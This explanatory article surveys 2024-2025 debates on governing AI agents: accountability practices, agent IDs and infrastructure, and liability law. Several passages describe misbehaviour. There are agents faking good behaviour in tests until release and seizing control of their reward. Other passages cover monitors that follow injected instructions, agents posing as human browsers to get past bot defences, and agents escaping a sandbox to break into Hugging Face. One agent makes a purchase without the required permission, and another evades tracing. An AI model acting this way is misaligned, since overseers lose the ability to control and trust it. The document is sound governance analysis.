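# The debate over governing AI agents, 2024 to 2025

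## What is an AI agent, and what did OpenAI and Google DeepMind first propose?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. If someone wants a chocolate cake, a chatbot gives them a recipe, while an agent works out the ingredients, finds shops that sell them and arranges delivery. The idea is not new, as Toner, Bansemer and colleagues noted in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (2024), but progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, brought new excitement about building general-purpose agents. From the end of 2023, companies, researchers, lawyers and governments debated what the people who build and use agents should be required to do.

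In December 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published an early proposal, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper distinguishes three parties. The model developer trains the AI model on which the agent runs. The deployer builds the agent around that model, connects it to tools and offers it to users. The user starts the agent and gives it its goal. For a scheduling assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, OpenAI is the model developer. It shares the role of deployer with another firm, because OpenAI runs the model and connects it to tools, while the other firm designs the app and supplies the template for the invitations. The customer who asks for a meeting is the user.

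Shavit and colleagues treated being an agent as a matter of degree, which they called "agenticness" and split into four components:

- **Goal complexity:** how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers questions about programming and law ranks above one that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
- **Environmental complexity:** how complicated the settings are in which it can succeed. Playing any board game expertly counts for more than playing only chess.
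- **Adaptability:** how well it copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff still beat rule-based phone systems here.
- **Independent execution:** how far it can get reliably without human help, as with a car that drives itself under certain conditions.

A scale like this has no natural point at which duties should begin, which matters later, when other researchers try to draw a line.

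### OpenAI's seven practices

Shavit and colleagues invented a case to show how easily blame can shift between parties when an AI agent causes harm. A user tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked purchases without approval, the user could have withheld the ability to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues proposed that some human party must always be accountable, and offered seven practices as a starting point for an agreed baseline that could be used after an accident to judge who had fallen short.

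Before an agent is switched on, the deployer or the user should test whether it can do the intended job reliably in the conditions it will meet. One early deployer, building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services, split the job into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and tested each separately. The paper acknowledges that an agent can pass all such tests and still fail when it has to chain the steps together, and that real use will produce unusual situations no tester anticipated. It offers few better remedies than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

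As an illustration, suppose that each step of an agent's task succeeds 99% of the time, that the steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. The chance that 100 steps all succeed is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time, a tenfold cut in the error rate. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so this is not a forecast.

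Human approval can get around the problem without a better model. If only five of the hundred steps are irreversible, such as payments, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one error among them is about 5%. A user who checks all five and catches nine in ten errors reduces that to about 0.5%, but a user who clicks "approve" without reading leaves it at 5%.

The deployer should ask for approval before high-stakes actions, and the hard part is giving the user enough context to judge them. Shavit and colleagues noted that people who must approve many decisions will make each one quickly and with less thought. They asked whether minimum review times could prevent this, but left the question open. By their reasoning, asking for consent at each of a hundred steps could well protect the user less than asking at five.

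A deployer can also rule out some actions entirely, such as controlling weapons, or make the agent stop at intervals until a human reauthorises it. But an agent that can send email could get around a ban by persuading a person to do what it may not do itself. The paper recommended monitored network channels and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), but doubted that existing sandboxes would contain highly capable agents. That doubt looks well founded, because in July 2026 OpenAI's own supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

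The model developer is mainly responsible for an agent's default behaviour. Users do not want to explain every preference before getting help, so the model needs sensible default assumptions, such as that users would rather not spend money. It should also choose the least disruptive action that still does the job. It should ask when the user's aim is unclear, but asking too often is tiresome for users and can draw out private information. Knowing the user better does not guarantee good results either, since some models had already shown a tendency to tell people what they seemed to believe.

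The fourth practice falls to deployers, who should show users the agent's reasoning and keep a record of its actions. Keeping a record slows the agent much less than requiring approval, so it can cover far more actions, but it suits those that someone can still undo. Language models can write out their reasoning in plain language before acting, but "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" warns that this reasoning sometimes plays no part in how the model reaches its answer, and that agents may produce thousands of words per action, more than a user can follow. An agent asked to explain itself afterwards is likely to make up a justification. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes the practice harder to rely on.

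If people cannot keep up with the records, a second AI system might be able to review them. Either the deployer or the user can set up this monitor to check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals. Using the same model as the monitor can double the computing cost. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss mistakes the larger one makes, and deployers who compete on price will feel pressure to spend less on monitoring. The monitor also shares the agent's weaknesses, such as vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. When the monitor reads the same text, it may also follow those instructions and fail to report the attack.

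Attributability means giving each running copy of an agent an identifier that can be traced back to its user. This idea became a separate debate, and Chan and co-authors developed it much further.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also says that the deployer should make sure the user can always stop the agent and any sub-agents it has started. The user should be able to stop the agent completely or block one kind of action, for example by withdrawing its access to a bank account. Stopping partway through a task can cause problems, so an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations should have a script ready to tell those two people that the meeting may not happen. The paper concedes that such fallbacks become harder to prepare as tasks grow more complicated, and that in some cases a decent fallback would need another agent. It also recommends that data-centre operators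 be able to shut down a harmful agent when its user will not. To do this, operators need to know roughly what is running on their machines, which reduces privacy somewhat.

Shavit and colleagues wrote that their seven practices were insufficient on their own, even for the systems of 2023. None of the practices covers protecting agents against hijacking, although they expected it to be a serious problem, and they took no firm view on how to allocate accountability among the parties. The paper is roughly a list of tasks and who should do them, followed by several pages of open questions. That seems about right for a first attempt, but a court or regulator could not have applied it as it stood.

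### DeepMind's wider question

Most of these practices concern one agent, its user and the firms behind it. The closing pages of OpenAI's paper also cover wider social effects. For example, a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time can keep a few staff to deal with the failures, but those staff will be no use if the whole system fails at once. In April 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their co-authors discussed such effects at far greater length.

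Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, defined an assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. They chose "function" over "ability" so that an assistant that sends the wrong email still counts as an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. Meeting the user's expectations requires more than obedience, because the assistant should also avoid methods that would surprise the user, or check first. By that standard, buying the plane ticket to Japan is a failure even if the user never mentioned flights.

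Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to human goals and values. Much of the earlier work on this problem asked whether a system serves whoever is in charge of it. Gabriel and colleagues argued that four parties matter: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. In their view, a system is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or when it does harm that benefits nobody.

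| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| Assistant | Society | Its manipulation spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The user gains the means to dominate others |
| Developer | User | The assistant manipulates the user for the company's ends |
| Developer | Society | The company profits while creating undue risk for others |
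| Society | User | National security rules limit users' freedom too far |
| Nobody | User | The system breaks and harms the user |
| Nobody | Society | The system is unfair, to no one's advantage |

The paper deliberately omits from its table cases where strong privacy protection deprives the developer of valuable data, because it treats them as a possible commercial problem rather than an ethical failure.

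The list helps identify conflicts that a test of user satisfaction would miss, but its weak point is the word "disproportionately". Gabriel and colleagues said that a society should judge what is proportionate by principles it reaches through fair deliberation, and they pointed to experiments in collecting public views for training models. That may be right in principle, but it gives very little guidance to a deployer who has to release a product next month.

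Some problems arise only when many assistants interact, even if each serves its user perfectly. In the report's example, Rita loves Japanese food, Robert prefers Italian, and each has asked an assistant to book their dinner together. The assistant that books first and won't compromise gets its user's way. Between friends this hardly matters. But if Rita and Robert are elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care, an assistant that wins by committing first is coercing the other side, and neither of them may realise that the software is responsible. Across a population, assistants that each pursue their own user's advantage can leave everybody worse off.

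Speed is a further danger when assistants interact. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost a trillion dollars in value in fifteen minutes and recovered most of it within the next twenty. Many experts blame automated trading programs that reacted to one another's sales, and the spiral ended only when an automatic circuit breaker paused trading. Testing a single assistant could not reveal such a spiral in advance. Gabriel and colleagues wanted research into similar circuit breakers for networks of assistants.

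This is part of what they called the "evaluation gap". Developers mostly test what a model can do, and much less often study how it affects people who use it over time or a society in which very many people use it. With misinformation, for example, one can count an assistant's false statements, measure how many users believe them, or track how far they spread, but a low count doesn't show that few users believe them or that they don't spread far. Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, and for some harms, such as manipulation, adequate tests were limited or did not exist.

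Three of the many recommendations bear directly on governance. Developers should give outside security researchers access to assistants before release. They should monitor how assistants behave in use and be able to restrict or disable them quickly when an unforeseen misuse appears. Developers and policymakers should set up channels for reporting incidents, so that other companies and the regulator can learn from one company's accident.

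### The case against building some agents

Researchers at both companies assumed that capable agents were coming and asked how to manage them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), argued instead that "long-term planning agents" should not exist yet. Its co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. Long-term planning agents are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it seems to serve a given goal better over a long period. The leading example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward, a score that its trainers control.

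The argument begins with the fact that people who give the reward can also withhold it. If it had the opportunity, an agent that maximises reward and plans far better than humans would score higher by taking control of the reward and making sure that nobody could interfere afterwards.

The next premise is that tests are unlikely to reveal this. A test that offers a real chance of escape is itself dangerous, and an agent that recognises a mock test has a strong incentive to behave well until its release. Cohen told Jakub Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast, that trick tests might work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail with the first agent able to recognise them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) raises the further possibility that an agent might act harmlessly until a fixed date by which it will already be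 in use.

Finally, no one knows how to build an agent that could escape human control but would choose not to. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the law should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to make them. Their proposal included mandatory reporting and production controls. Cohen added in the interview that lawmakers should relax the ban once there is a scientific way to verify that such agents are safe.

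The best reply accepts the argument's logic but disputes how many systems it covers. Cohen conceded to Kraus that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even magnificent, and that a ban would have to rely on proxies for capability and would wrongly include some systems. Cohen also described the chatbots of the time as weak reinforcement learners that owed their strength to imitating human text, and the argument applies much less to imitators. This second point is weaker now because developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning. Proxies remain a problem, since a limit on computing power, for example, would stop useful systems along with dangerous ones. Whether that loss is justified depends on how likely one thinks the escape scenario is.

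There are also ways to narrow the ban. Cohen has designed an agent that works in a sealed room with one person and stops collecting reward before the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from affecting the outside world. Cohen admitted that it would be awkward to connect to the economy. Companies would also be unlikely to choose it on their own. In *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a safer path called "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world rather than act in it.

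In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all at Hugging Face, reached a similar-sounding conclusion from more ordinary worries. They set out five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a program prints what the model produces. At the next three, the model picks between branches of a program, then chooses which tools to use, then decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest, which they called "fully autonomous", the model writes and runs new code.

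Mitchell and colleagues' main premise is that risk grows as people hand over control. They examined how rising autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. On security, they argued that developers control what code an agent can use at the four lower levels of autonomy, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open breaches the developers never foresaw. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy, and recalled a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only human cross-checking exposed the error. They recommended agents that leave people some control.

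The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. It relies on claims from product marketing, industry surveys, news articles and research, and does not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Its tables also show some benefits, such as efficiency and help for users, increasing with autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with "no clear benefit". In response to the argument that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most work) could help with climate change or hunger, the paper says that even such a system should remain under some human control. This is a fair answer to people who want full autonomy for its own sake, but few of those who deploy agents want that.

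A more damaging reply is that the line Mitchell and colleagues drew would rule out useful coding agents. Read literally, their top level includes a coding assistant that works in a sandbox, with a programmer reviewing its changes. Such agents are now everyday tools in software companies, and they are useful because they write code, run it, look at the result and correct it. Shavit and colleagues had listed this ability among the benefits of agents in 2023. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues did offer a narrower wording, code "beyond predefined constraints", which would allow the sandboxed assistant as long as it stays inside the sandbox.

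## How could others tell which agent is acting, and for whom?

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent usually can't tell which agent sent it, what limits the agent works under or who is behind it. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an agent an identifier, similar to a business registration. It would include information about the user and perhaps about the underlying model and its certificates. They thought identification should often stay optional, to limit surveillance, but a bank or anyone about to hand over private data could demand it before dealing with the agent.

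Criminals would have strong reasons to forge identifiers, and some victims never deal with the agent at all. If an agent helps a hacker write malware, the people whose computers the malware damages have no chance to ask the agent for identification.

A hypothetical fraud helps show what each of three later papers added. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford led all three. Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to collect money from small firms with false invoices. The agent starts a sub-agent run by a different deployer, and the sub-agent sends the invoices and takes payment through an online payment service. A bakery pays $4,000, discovers the fraud and complains to the payment service.

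### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues examined three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

An agent identifier is attached to what the agent produces, for example as a watermark on an image or a line at the top of a request to a website. It can show only that an agent is involved, or it can identify which one. A bank, the other party to a deal or another agent might be able to see it. The identifier could also link to an "agent card" that lists safety test results, the tools the agent can use, the goal its user set and the people involved. A payment service could then reject agents that don't meet its security standards.

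Real-time monitoring is mainly a job for the deployer, which can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, while a payment service sees only the requests it receives. Monitoring doesn't require storing the data. A messaging app, for example, can delete a harmful message as soon as it trips a filter, without keeping people's conversations. This matters to companies that worry about trade secrets, and some cloud providers already promised to check for abuse without keeping logs, though Google still kept them for 72 hours. A filter catches only what it can recognise immediately, such as a breach of a spending limit. But real-time monitoring can also compare agents, and many agents raising prices together may point to collusion that no single agent's record would reveal.

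Activity logs help people investigate harm that is discovered later. If an agent hires staff for a company over several years, bias in its choices may show only in the combined records of many companies, so the logs may have to outlast the agent. More detailed logs are more useful but also more intrusive. Chan and colleagues wanted each party to get only the access it needed. A researcher might see only statistics, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need for a particular user's records.

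In the invoice fraud, the payment service finds the sub-agent's identifier on the payment request, and an investigator asks the sub-agent's deployer for its logs. The logs contain the invoices and the instructions behind them. But the instructions came from an agent at another company, and the logs may not show who was using that agent.

These measures depend on a deployer, but users can also download a model and run an agent themselves, on their own computer or on rented machines, where no deployer sees the traffic. Compute providers, the companies that own the rented machines, could notice a large fleet of agents because it uses so much computing power. They could then ask the customer to prove that identifiers or logs are in place. This would do nothing about a fraudster running a single agent on a home computer. It would also seriously harm privacy, because a handful of providers dominate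 the market and watching their customers would amount to watching much of society.

Websites and payment services also have some leverage, since they could refuse agents without identifiers. An agent might get around such a refusal by clicking through the site as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggested voluntary standards as a way to learn where these measures work, and did not call for immediate adoption of any of them.

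### An ID for each instance

The second paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, June 2024), compared an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one particular plane and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. An ID for "ChatGPT" as a whole would be too coarse, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. Existing credentials don't follow an agent from one service to the next. The access key that lets software use a hotel-booking service, for instance, identifies a user or device only at that service.

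An ID consists of an identifier and attributes, which are any facts about the instance that might help someone decide how to deal with it. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggested that deployers begin with the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or that it started. The last item is the one that matters in the invoice fraud, because the sub-agent's ID leads to the original agent's ID, and so to a deployer that can look up the fraudster's account.

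Deciding what counts as one instance takes some care. A reloaded session should probably keep its old ID, since earlier incidents may still be relevant. If a user goes back to an earlier answer and continues from it in two directions, each branch should get its own ID with a link to the original. Users can easily avoid these links by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

For a counterparty to rely on an ID, the system has to withstand three attacks:

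- Tampering means changing an ID on its way to the counterparty. The encrypted connections that protect online banking already guard against this.
- ID spoofing means inventing an ID and passing it off as one from a trusted company. The company can sign its IDs digitally, and a third party can confirm that the signing key is really the company's.
- Instance spoofing means attaching somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent. The defence is to bind the ID cryptographically to each output, much as the C2PA standard binds information about origin to an image.

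An authentic ID can still be misleading. OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have given readers outdated information.

Chan and colleagues proposed only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. Services might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in, since otherwise people who run their own agents could lose access or have to switch to a commercial deployer. A free service that issues IDs might eventually solve that problem, as Let's Encrypt did for website security certificates.

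A fraudster, however, can decline to show an ID and accept the slower service. For scam phone calls, Chan and colleagues considered having the telephone company require one, but they conceded that police could often trace such calls through internet addresses, so IDs might only save investigators time.

### From IDs to infrastructure

By January 2025 the proposal covered much more than IDs. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) used "agent infrastructure" to mean shared systems and protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. They argued that training better agents would not be enough, just as road safety depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. They described nine types of infrastructure with three functions: attribution, interaction and response.

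| Function | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a legally responsible person or organisation |
| Attribution | Certification | Makes, checks and withdraws claims about an agent |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify an instance and link to information about it |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from other traffic |
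| Interaction | Oversight layers | Let a person or trusted system step in |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Gives agents shared rules for exchanging messages |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements, for example through escrow |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harm from people and agents |
| Response | Rollbacks | Cancel or undo an agent's actions |

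Some of these measures help a company even if nobody else adopts them. An oversight layer can stop a malfunctioning agent, and a rollback can repair its mistakes. But an agent ID is useful only if counterparties recognise it, and a communication protocol is useful only if both sides use it.

Identity binding means checking who someone is, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. That person could be the user, a manager who reviews the agent's work, or an insurer that has agreed to cover some of the harm. Banks already check their customers' identities, but many online services know only a pseudonym. In the invoice fraud, binding would give the investigator a legal name where the deployer's records might otherwise hold only a throwaway email address. It would not settle whether that person is legally required to pay.

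One objection is that this would destroy anonymity, which protects whistleblowers and people at risk of harassment. Even an ID without a name could work like a tracking cookie if many websites record it. Chan and colleagues replied that an agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. A trusted intermediary would keep the name and release it only under set conditions, such as a criminal investigation. This would protect people well from curious shops and advertisers, but less well from an overreaching government that forces the intermediary to open its records or a thief who breaks into them.

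Certification would let a counterparty check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes confidential information afterwards. But certificates may be worthless. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Chan and colleagues suggested overseeing the certifiers and making them disclose their methods. These measures would help only if the claim can be checked. A list of an agent's tools is fairly easy to verify, but nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule.

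Rollbacks would undo an agent's actions, much as banks void fraudulent payments. The bakery could get its $4,000 back if the payment service can still reverse the transfer. Two users could also agree that a trade between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot, can't be undone. Merchants may also resist rollbacks because they can't plan stock around orders that might be reversed.

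Easy refunds could also make users and developers careless. Chan and colleagues proposed borrowing from insurance by offering rollbacks only to users who pay a premium or bear part of each loss. If a user had to cover the first $100 of every reversed purchase, for instance, they would still have a reason to check the agent's orders. But the charge would have to fall on whoever could have prevented the mistake, and a user can do little about a badly trained model.

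### Where the trail breaks

If all these measures are in place, the investigator can trace the bakery's payment to the sub-agent's ID, then to the original agent, and then to the fraudster's verified name. But if the fraudster runs both agents on a home computer, there is no deployer to attach IDs, keep logs or answer questions. The payment service can refuse to deal with such agents, but once it has accepted one, the investigator has to rely on ordinary evidence such as internet addresses and bank accounts. Reports from victims then become more important, because nobody else can watch the agent.

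A stolen ID is worse in one respect, because it points to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warned that innocent users might lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system had failed. They said that investigators should not rely on an ID alone, and that everyone who can see a compromised ID should be told it is compromised.

### What companies adopted

Developers have been slow to disclose even basic safety information. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, February 2025), the first public database of deployed agents, found ample information about what agents could do but little about their safety. A later edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents and suggests that little had changed. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields, or 56%. Across all topics, information was missing for 198 of 1,350 fields, or 15%, as the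 University of Cambridge reported in *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

An empty field in the AI Agent Index doesn't prove that a company did no testing. According to the index's *Further Details*, the researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 agents received substantive comments.

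Most of the agents did not tell users or third parties by default that they were AI. At least six imitated human browsing to get past websites' defences against bots, the evasion Chan and colleagues had worried about in 2024. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's agent, Comet, because it did not identify itself when using Amazon's services.

Industry protocols made more progress in 2025, though each verifies less than a full agent ID would. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April, lets agents from different companies describe their abilities and exchange tasks. It can authenticate the software making a request, but that doesn't in itself identify the user. With Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare promoted from May, an agent's operator signs its web requests so that a site can check which operator sent them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September, uses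 digitally signed "mandates" to show that a user authorised a purchase. This would not have protected the bakery, because it did authorise its payment.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental attempt to trace agents that carry no ID. The difficulty is that a victim sees what an agent does, while the company hosting its model has logs linked to an account, and neither can connect the two. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had this problem. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its own evaluation, but the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

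The researchers plant a recognisable signal where the agent will read it. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, notes when the agent read the signal and asks model hosts to search their logs around that time. A made-up reference code is enough if the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, and the researchers recovered every code they planted in conversations. An owner can remove such codes by rewriting all incoming text, so the researchers also planted a secret combination of traits, such as a writing style, and counted a session as a match if it contained enough of them.

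Planting five traits made it possible to recover 96.4% of marked conversations, with 1.5% of unmarked ones wrongly matched. Simple paraphrasing reduced recovery to 83.1%. An adversary who knew the full list of possible traits and rewrote each one reduced it to 19.2%. With nine planted traits, recovery was 84.7% under the same kind of attack. That attack also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, so an agent that hid this way lost information it had meant to send.

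Even a 1.5% error rate would wrongly flag about 150 conversations if 10,000 others were under way at the time, so Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a list for people to review. The conversations in their study were also synthetic, and the method needs hosts to keep logs, which conflicts with promises not to keep them. It can't trace agents that run entirely on their owner's machines, a limit Chan and colleagues also faced in 2024.

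An international group of AI researchers, companies and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 found the most agreement on using identity credentials made for agents to attribute their actions, although compliance was uneven. Tools for detecting and remedying harm were less mature, and most monitoring still happened inside individual companies' systems. It is a little surprising that attribution was further along, since a single company can benefit from being able to undo an agent's actions, while IDs need wide adoption. One likely reason is that websites and payment firms want to know whom they are dealing with, whereas whoever reverses a transaction may have to bear the cost.

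## Who should pay when an agent causes harm?

Tracing an agent to a person doesn't settle whether that person should pay for the harm. In OpenAI's example of an agent that buys an unwanted plane ticket to Japan, everyone involved is easy to identify, but the user, the deployer, the model developer and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the other three.

Shavit and colleagues wanted a human party to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. That party can be a person, a company or another legal body, but not an AI system alone. This principle doesn't determine which party should pay, and the paper says that the answer may vary with the setting. More responsibility may fall on the doctor if a hospital uses an agent to diagnose patients, and more on the company if it sells a similar agent to the public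 as an app.

Something like the ticket purchase has happened on a small scale. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent it released in January 2025, to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts how a Washington Post reporter learned from a credit card notification that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking.

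### Borrowing from the law of human agents

Agency law governs the relationship between those who act for others, called agents, and those they act for, called principals. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combined this law with the economics of delegation to work out what might go wrong with AI agents. It used agency law as an "analytic lens" and did not claim that the law applies directly to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, states that a computer program cannot "at present" be an agent or a principal.

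Suppose a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. Kolt described four problems that would arise:

- Information asymmetry: the user can't easily tell beforehand whether the agent is up to the job, or afterwards whether it did the job properly. A human agent must report important facts to the principal, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows".
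- Authority: the instruction doesn't say which website to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent has to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification.
- Loyalty: a human agent must put the principal's interests first. Evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own was limited, though growing, but the companies that build them certainly have interests, and an agent might use a customer's confidential information for marketing.
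- Further delegation: a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. An AI agent can start sub-agents or hire people online, and it is unclear whether they should report to the agent or to the user.

The usual ways of controlling human agents work less well on AI agents. A bonus or a fine changes a person's behaviour because people care about money, but an AI agent doesn't by default. Training it to care would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Bonuses also don't help when an agent fails because it lacks the skill for an unfamiliar task, which happens often. People struggle to monitor an agent that acts faster than they can follow, and AI monitors share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Prison and disgrace do not deter software, and an agent trained to value its freedom might resist being switched off.

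This argument is convincing about disciplining the agent itself, but the companies and people behind it still respond to lawsuits. Kolt therefore asked who among them should be liable, in what circumstances, and under what standard of care.

Kolt suggested deciding who should pay by looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the ticket example, that is the deployer, which could have added a confirmation step and can probably afford the refund. Applying agency law unchanged could instead shift liability away from the deployer, because a principal's liability often depends on how much control the principal exercises. Companies could then reduce their exposure by controlling their agents less.

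In some circumstances, agency law makes principals liable for harmful acts they authorised, and also for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule could apply to companies that design and deploy AI agents. But the law limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubted that the limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

The law holds human agents with special skills to a higher standard of care, so by analogy it should hold an AI agent built for tax advice to a higher standard on tax than a general assistant. Kolt warned that large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies with less money for safety.

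### Third parties and divided loyalty

Desai and Riedl agreed that agency law is useful only by analogy, but criticised Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals. Agency law also protects third parties, who need to know who the principal is to judge whether the principal can pay. A human agent who hides the principal's existence can become personally liable on the contract. This rule can't apply to software, which has no money to honour a contract.

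They argued that online commerce already provides many of the same protections. Payment systems check the buyer, spending limits restrict an agent's authority, and a website can reject agents that generate too many returns. They also wanted agents to disclose that they are AI. These protections help, but they wouldn't stop the purchase of the ticket to Japan. The airline received a valid payment for a genuine ticket, and checking that the buyer can pay doesn't show that the buyer wanted to go.

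Desai and Riedl's argument about loyalty points to a harm that users may never notice. Suppose a user asks for a record player under $450, and the agent buys one for $350 from a seller that pays the agent's company a commission. Another seller offered the same model for $300. The agent has followed its instructions but cost the user $50. Desai and Riedl pointed out that OpenAI's published rules for its models in February 2025 ranked a deployer's instructions above a user's, and allowed a shop's assistant to steer customers away from a question about a competitor's product. Legally, such an assistant would resemble the shop's agent, even if customers thought of it as theirs.

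Desai and Riedl therefore recommend that developers train agents to be loyal to the user, with an exception, taken from their earlier *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), for actions that break the law. But they mainly offered this as good practice, and a company that earns commissions has an obvious reason not to adopt it.

### Was the deployer careless?

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. One well-known test, from the US judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the average loss it would prevent.

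Suppose the ticket costs $1,500 and an agent makes a mistake like this in one of every 1,000 tasks. The average loss is $1.50 per task. If a confirmation step costs $0.10 per task and reduces the rate to one in 10,000, the average loss falls to $0.15. The deployer could spend $0.10 to save $1.35, so leaving the step out looks negligent. Many users click "approve" without reading, but the step would pay for itself as long as users caught more than one mistake in fifteen.

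The result depends on an error rate that the deployer may not know. If the costs stay the same and the precaution still catches nine mistakes in ten, it is worthwhile only if the agent errs more often than about once in 13,500 tasks. A deployer can't tell whether its agent is that reliable from 1,000 test tasks without a mistake, because an agent with an error rate of three in 1,000 would still pass that test about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above one in 13,500 with 95% confidence, the deployer would need about 40,000 tasks without a mistake, in conditions that resemble real use.

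Rare, large losses are harder still. If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million, the average loss is $10 per task, more than six times the average loss from the plane tickets, yet ordinary testing would almost never reveal the risk.

An injured user knows even less than the deployer, and would need the deployer's logs to prove much. If ignorance were a good defence, deployers would have a reason not to test their agents. A court could avoid this by treating the failure to test as careless in itself, or by asking whether the deployer followed accepted practice. OpenAI's seven practices might one day provide a standard for that.

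### Alternatives to negligence

Other rules would give different answers in the ticket case, at least in rough terms:

| Rule | What decides the case | Who would probably bear the $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether someone failed to take reasonable care | The deployer, if it omitted a cheap confirmation step |
| General strict liability | Whether the agent caused the loss | The company the law names, however careful it was |
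| Product liability | Whether a defective product caused a type of harm the law covers | The user, because the loss is purely financial |
| A principal's liability | Whether the airline had reason to think the user had authorised the purchase | The user, for whom the agent was acting |
| Legal personhood with compulsory insurance | Whether the agent was responsible | The agent's insurer |

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) set out the case for placing it on the companies that provide agents. Users may be unable to spot or fix a defect, so the provider can usually prevent accidents more cheaply. Strict liability also gives companies good reason to keep track of mistakes, since they have to pay for them whether or not they knew about them.

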